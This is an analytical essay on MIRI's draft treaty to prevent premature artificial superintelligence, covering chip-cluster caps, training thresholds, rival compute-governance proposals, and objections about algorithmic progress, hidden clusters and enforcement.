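The most detailed draft treaty on AI development is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until they can do so safely, which might take decades. Like the Iran deal, the treaty combines numerical limits with inspections. Companies could keep serving the models they already have.

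### What counts as a cluster

The agreement would require governments to register every "covered chip cluster" and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

To stop owners from evading the rule by dividing their chips, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are networked to work on the same job, or if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a cluster even if no cable joined them.

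MIRI chose 25 Gb/s because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The figure would be far too high as an interconnect limit. It is 25,000 times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggested for a pod, and more than 200 times Covenant-72B's stated upload speed. It equals 3.1 GB/s, slightly more than the average traffic of ordinary training in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server test. Training one model across several small sites would still be illegal, because the sites would be working on the same job, but inspectors would have to discover that they were.

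### Sixteen H100s and the training thresholds

The agreement also limits the total number of operations in a training run. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year:

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³

Scher and colleagues assume, more cautiously, that an evader would use 8-bit numbers and reach 50 per cent of peak. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so the same chips would reach each threshold two and a half times as fast.

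| Operations in the run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| Above 10²³ | Banned for further training of models older than the agreement | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned for all models | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster cap suits the ban on new large models because one unregistered cluster would take 2 to 5 years to reach 10²⁴ operations and 7 to 17 years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

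The cluster cap is a weaker safeguard against improving existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and released the weights of many. Anyone with 16 H100s could fine-tune one of these past the 10²³ limit within months. Reaching that limit with reinforcement learning would take one to four years at the 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes. The draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether operations used to generate rollouts count. Negotiators would have to settle this, because generating rollouts usually occupies most of the hardware.

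### What a registered cluster may do

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents determines which clusters are exempt from monitoring but does not limit the size of a serving cluster. A single GB200 rack with 72 Nvidia chips, which the draft gives as an example of a covered cluster, has the computing power of about 180 H100s, or eleven times the threshold. A company could run thousands of these racks if it registered them and accepted inspections.

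Small operators could serve fairly large models without registering. Sixteen H100s could hold DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits per weight, with room left for the caches of about 2,000 conversations of 4,000 tokens each.

Governments would have 120 days to find their covered clusters and list each one's location, chips and interconnects. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

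Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. The coalition's technical body could also restrict the bandwidth between chips, their arithmetic speed or their memory bandwidth to separate inference from training, and restrict their number formats to separate AI from other computing. The draft sets no levels for these restrictions, so an interconnect limit would be an optional aid to inspection. If the technical body could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

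Registered clusters could also train models within the thresholds. For a run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review and use only training methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so neither country's companies could train even a medium-sized model without the other country's consent.

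The draft lets the coalition's governing council limit annual chip production, though it does not directly cap a country's total serving capacity. The production limit would stop a country from stockpiling chips under the agreement and then withdrawing to train on them.

### The memory test of April 2026

Within five months MIRI found a gap in its definition. Using Rahman's simulator of distributed training, it concluded that someone could secretly spread thousands of chips among small sites, each below the registration threshold. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

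In April 2026, MIRI therefore extended the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Because each site in low-communication training must normally hold the whole training state, this limits an unregistered site to models of at most 80 billion parameters.

The change matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their computing power. Under the original definition, an owner could have kept 107 H20s unregistered, with about 10.3 TB of combined memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3's training state of roughly 8 TB. The new definition lowers the limit to 13 H20s. It also lowers the limit for H200s from 16 to 9, but the limit for H100s stays at 16.

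MIRI estimates that the memory test would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The test would also require owners of chips suited to serving to register at a much lower level of computing power. That burden is reasonable if registered owners can still serve models, but a ban on clusters above the same size would make it impossible to serve the largest models.

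### Other ways to set a limit

Other proposals differ over whether to limit training runs, chips or a company's use of them. In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) sets out a plan to prevent artificial general intelligence. The plan would prohibit any model that exceeds a limit on either its training or the speed at which it runs. In *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposed that national regulators license AI development under limits set by an international commission.

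Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design that James Petrie and colleagues described in 2025, would put a secure processor beside each accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and block anything they forbade. The parties could change the rules later, so the manufacturer would not have to choose a permanent cap. Burga's export proposal would let buyers order more chips if the chips had approved security features, possibly including fixed sets.

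A more recent proposal would limit what companies do with their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide it between serving, safety work and research on new capabilities, and then move most of the research share to serving and safety. In the paper's example, the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and the share used for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

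| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Unmonitored clusters and training runs | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB; 10²⁴ operations | National governments, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training runs and the speed of a running model | 10²⁷ operations; 10²⁰ operations per second | National governments under an international agreement, helped by security features in chips |
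| *A Narrow Path* | AI development above set amounts of computation | Set by an international commission, which could lower it | National regulators, through licences |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever the parties agree | No fixed level | The secure processor |
| Burga's export rule | Chips each company may import without a licence | 200 H100-equivalents a year, or 1,700 with approved features | The exporting government |
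| Larsen and Dean | Share of computing power used for capabilities research | 15% | Companies, checked by an independent auditor |

MIRI's proposal would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, less than DeepSeek-V3 used. *Keep the Future Human* would set the cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. That is ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, so it would leave room for much more capable models. The second proposal's limit on running a model, 10²⁰ operations per second, is also generous, since reaching it would take about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

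Larsen and Dean's proposal comes closest to permitting serving while limiting training without changing the hardware. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They consider a year too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. But their plan would increase the serving fleet, and an operator that stopped complying could quickly return those chips to research.

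As of December 2026, no government was known to have adopted a cluster cap like MIRI's, and the US Congress had not passed one into law. The closest rules are US export controls, such as the licence requirement for large Chinese supercomputers, but these do not restrict clusters in the United States.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. MIRI replies that governments often seem unwilling to act until a crisis or public pressure changes their minds. It suggests that the United States and China first track chips at home, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This route is plausible, but so far neither government has committed to negotiating limits.

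### Better algorithms

The strongest technical objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. After four years it would be 0.2, within the range of consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed sevenfold.

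Anthropic strengthened this objection on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders had generally assumed.

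A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the largest ones. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that matching it with newer methods would still take about 10²⁶. A third user thought the news meant that secret projects were easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long.

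A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would still not be dangerous, because it would take about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of peak. A hidden data centre is the greater concern. About 8,000 H100s could do the same work in a year, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find only sites with about 10,000 or more. A state that hid a site of 8,000 could train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

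In response, MIRI proposes restricting research as well as computing power. The agreement would cover research on methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the computation they need, on distributed training, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

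They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It could also slow AI safety work, which often requires studying capable models and new training methods. Counting researchers becomes less useful if models can do the research themselves. Even so, a fixed cap cannot work for decades without some control over algorithms, and without the research restrictions it would probably last only a few years.

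Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public, letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. According to backslashN, the reasoning is that publishing better algorithms would be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore a bigger problem for Plan A than for MIRI's agreement, since the published algorithms would also help anyone with a hidden cluster.

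A limit could instead apply to a measure of the model's ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit, because they lower the loss too. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. A loss limit also relies on developers to measure the loss honestly, whereas inspectors can count chips.

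### How quickly a cap can change

Any cap on chips or operations will need regular revision, as the 2022 export rule and MIRI's memory test show. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep an outdated threshold in place, for example if its own companies benefited from it.

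This procedure is faster than amending a treaty, but it makes the cap depend on continued cooperation between rivals. With an automatic reduction, such as halving the cap every year unless both governments agreed otherwise, either government's veto would let the reduction proceed instead of blocking it. Yearly halving would also bring the cap down to one H100 within four years, whether or not algorithms had improved that much.

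### Too strict or too weak

Some critics think a cap of 16 H100s is needlessly low. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s about 2,000 years at half their peak 16-bit speed. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years to match those runs. A cap of 64 would spare more university laboratories and small companies from inspection.

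The right size for a cap depends on what it is supposed to prevent. MIRI wants to keep unmonitored clusters from reaching 10²⁴ operations, a threshold below the frontier. On its assumptions, 64 H100s could reach it in six months. Scher and colleagues chose such a low threshold because nobody can reliably predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Someone who thought 10²⁵ operations was safe could accept a cap of 160 H100-equivalents on the same reasoning. The dispute over the number of chips is therefore mostly about how dangerous a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might be.

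Other critics think the agreement is too weak because it leaves the chips in existence. By the earlier estimates, a fleet with a full training network could switch from serving to training within about a week and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in another month. Scher and colleagues write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories. Notes to an earlier draft, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discuss banning the production of new AI chips if governments can't monitor production.

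MIRI's draft treaty keeps the chips because serving existing models is valuable and access to chips gives countries a reason to join. It relies on enforcement to deter breakout. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable. But a government planning to break out would have no reason to give notice, and the others would have only weeks to agree on a response. Slow links between pods would give them more time, so the bandwidth limits that the draft leaves optional may be more important than it suggests.

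A more basic criticism is that running existing models might itself be dangerous. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if a model could do AI research, an agreement would have to control inference too and would need more intrusive monitoring. By December 2026, Kaplan was treating AI that improves itself without human oversight as something companies had to avoid. If models are already close to that point, a cap that allows unlimited serving on registered chips no longer addresses the main risk.

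### Chips outside the register

The cap is also far below the size at which inspectors can easily find a cluster. Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard it would be to find data centres with 1,000 chips, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. They argue that governments could also use sales records, require owners to report their chips, and question the technicians who build data centres.

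MIRI's reply is more convincing for frontier-scale runs than for small ones. MIRI estimates that a secret distributed run at the frontier would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it. A run just over 10²⁴ operations would need far fewer sites. About eight unregistered clusters of 16 H100s could complete it in a year at 40 per cent of peak, according to the joint formula of Charles and colleagues, and would cost around $4 million in total at 2025 prices. Few people would need to know about the run, and inspectors might never find the chips.

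The result would be a run slightly larger than the one that produced Llama 2 70B in 2023, though with better methods. The agreement could probably prevent secret training at the 2026 frontier but not enforce its own lowest ban on all training. Whether that matters depends again on how quickly algorithms improve.

### Objections from makers, buyers and users

Chipmakers and their customers have objected to built-in restrictions. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches and backdoors in chips, arguing that attackers could exploit them. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. A buyer that suspects a foreign government can disable its chips has good reason to choose another supplier.

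This objection is serious for remote controls but not for a cluster cap itself, because inspectors can check a cap by counting ordinary chips. A fixed bandwidth limit would not need a remote switch either. The objection applies more to MIRI's draft, which lists remote deactivation as one possible way to control chips. Chips that both sides could inspect, or limiters made by both sides, would reduce the suspicion but not remove it.

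Tracking chips also raises fears of surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, reports that several readers compared the plan's chip tracking to a "global panopticon". It replies that each country needs to know where the other's chips are so that neither has to rely on trust. MIRI's cap would affect almost no individuals, since few own $500,000 worth of chips. But MIRI's plan to monitor researchers would be more intrusive, and the cap would have to extend to home computers if algorithms kept improving.

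The agreement could also make serving models more expensive. Operators would have to admit inspectors, move some chips and give 14 days' notice before transferring any. If the technical body imposed bandwidth limits, they would prevent some efficient ways of serving. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give up the American lead in AI.

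Serving might become cheaper at first. Serving takes less than a third of Anthropic's computing budget, so a ban on large training runs would free many chips for users. But restrictions on more efficient chips would remove one of the main ways to lower costs later. Users would also be limited to existing models, small new ones, and any others that the coalition specifically approved.
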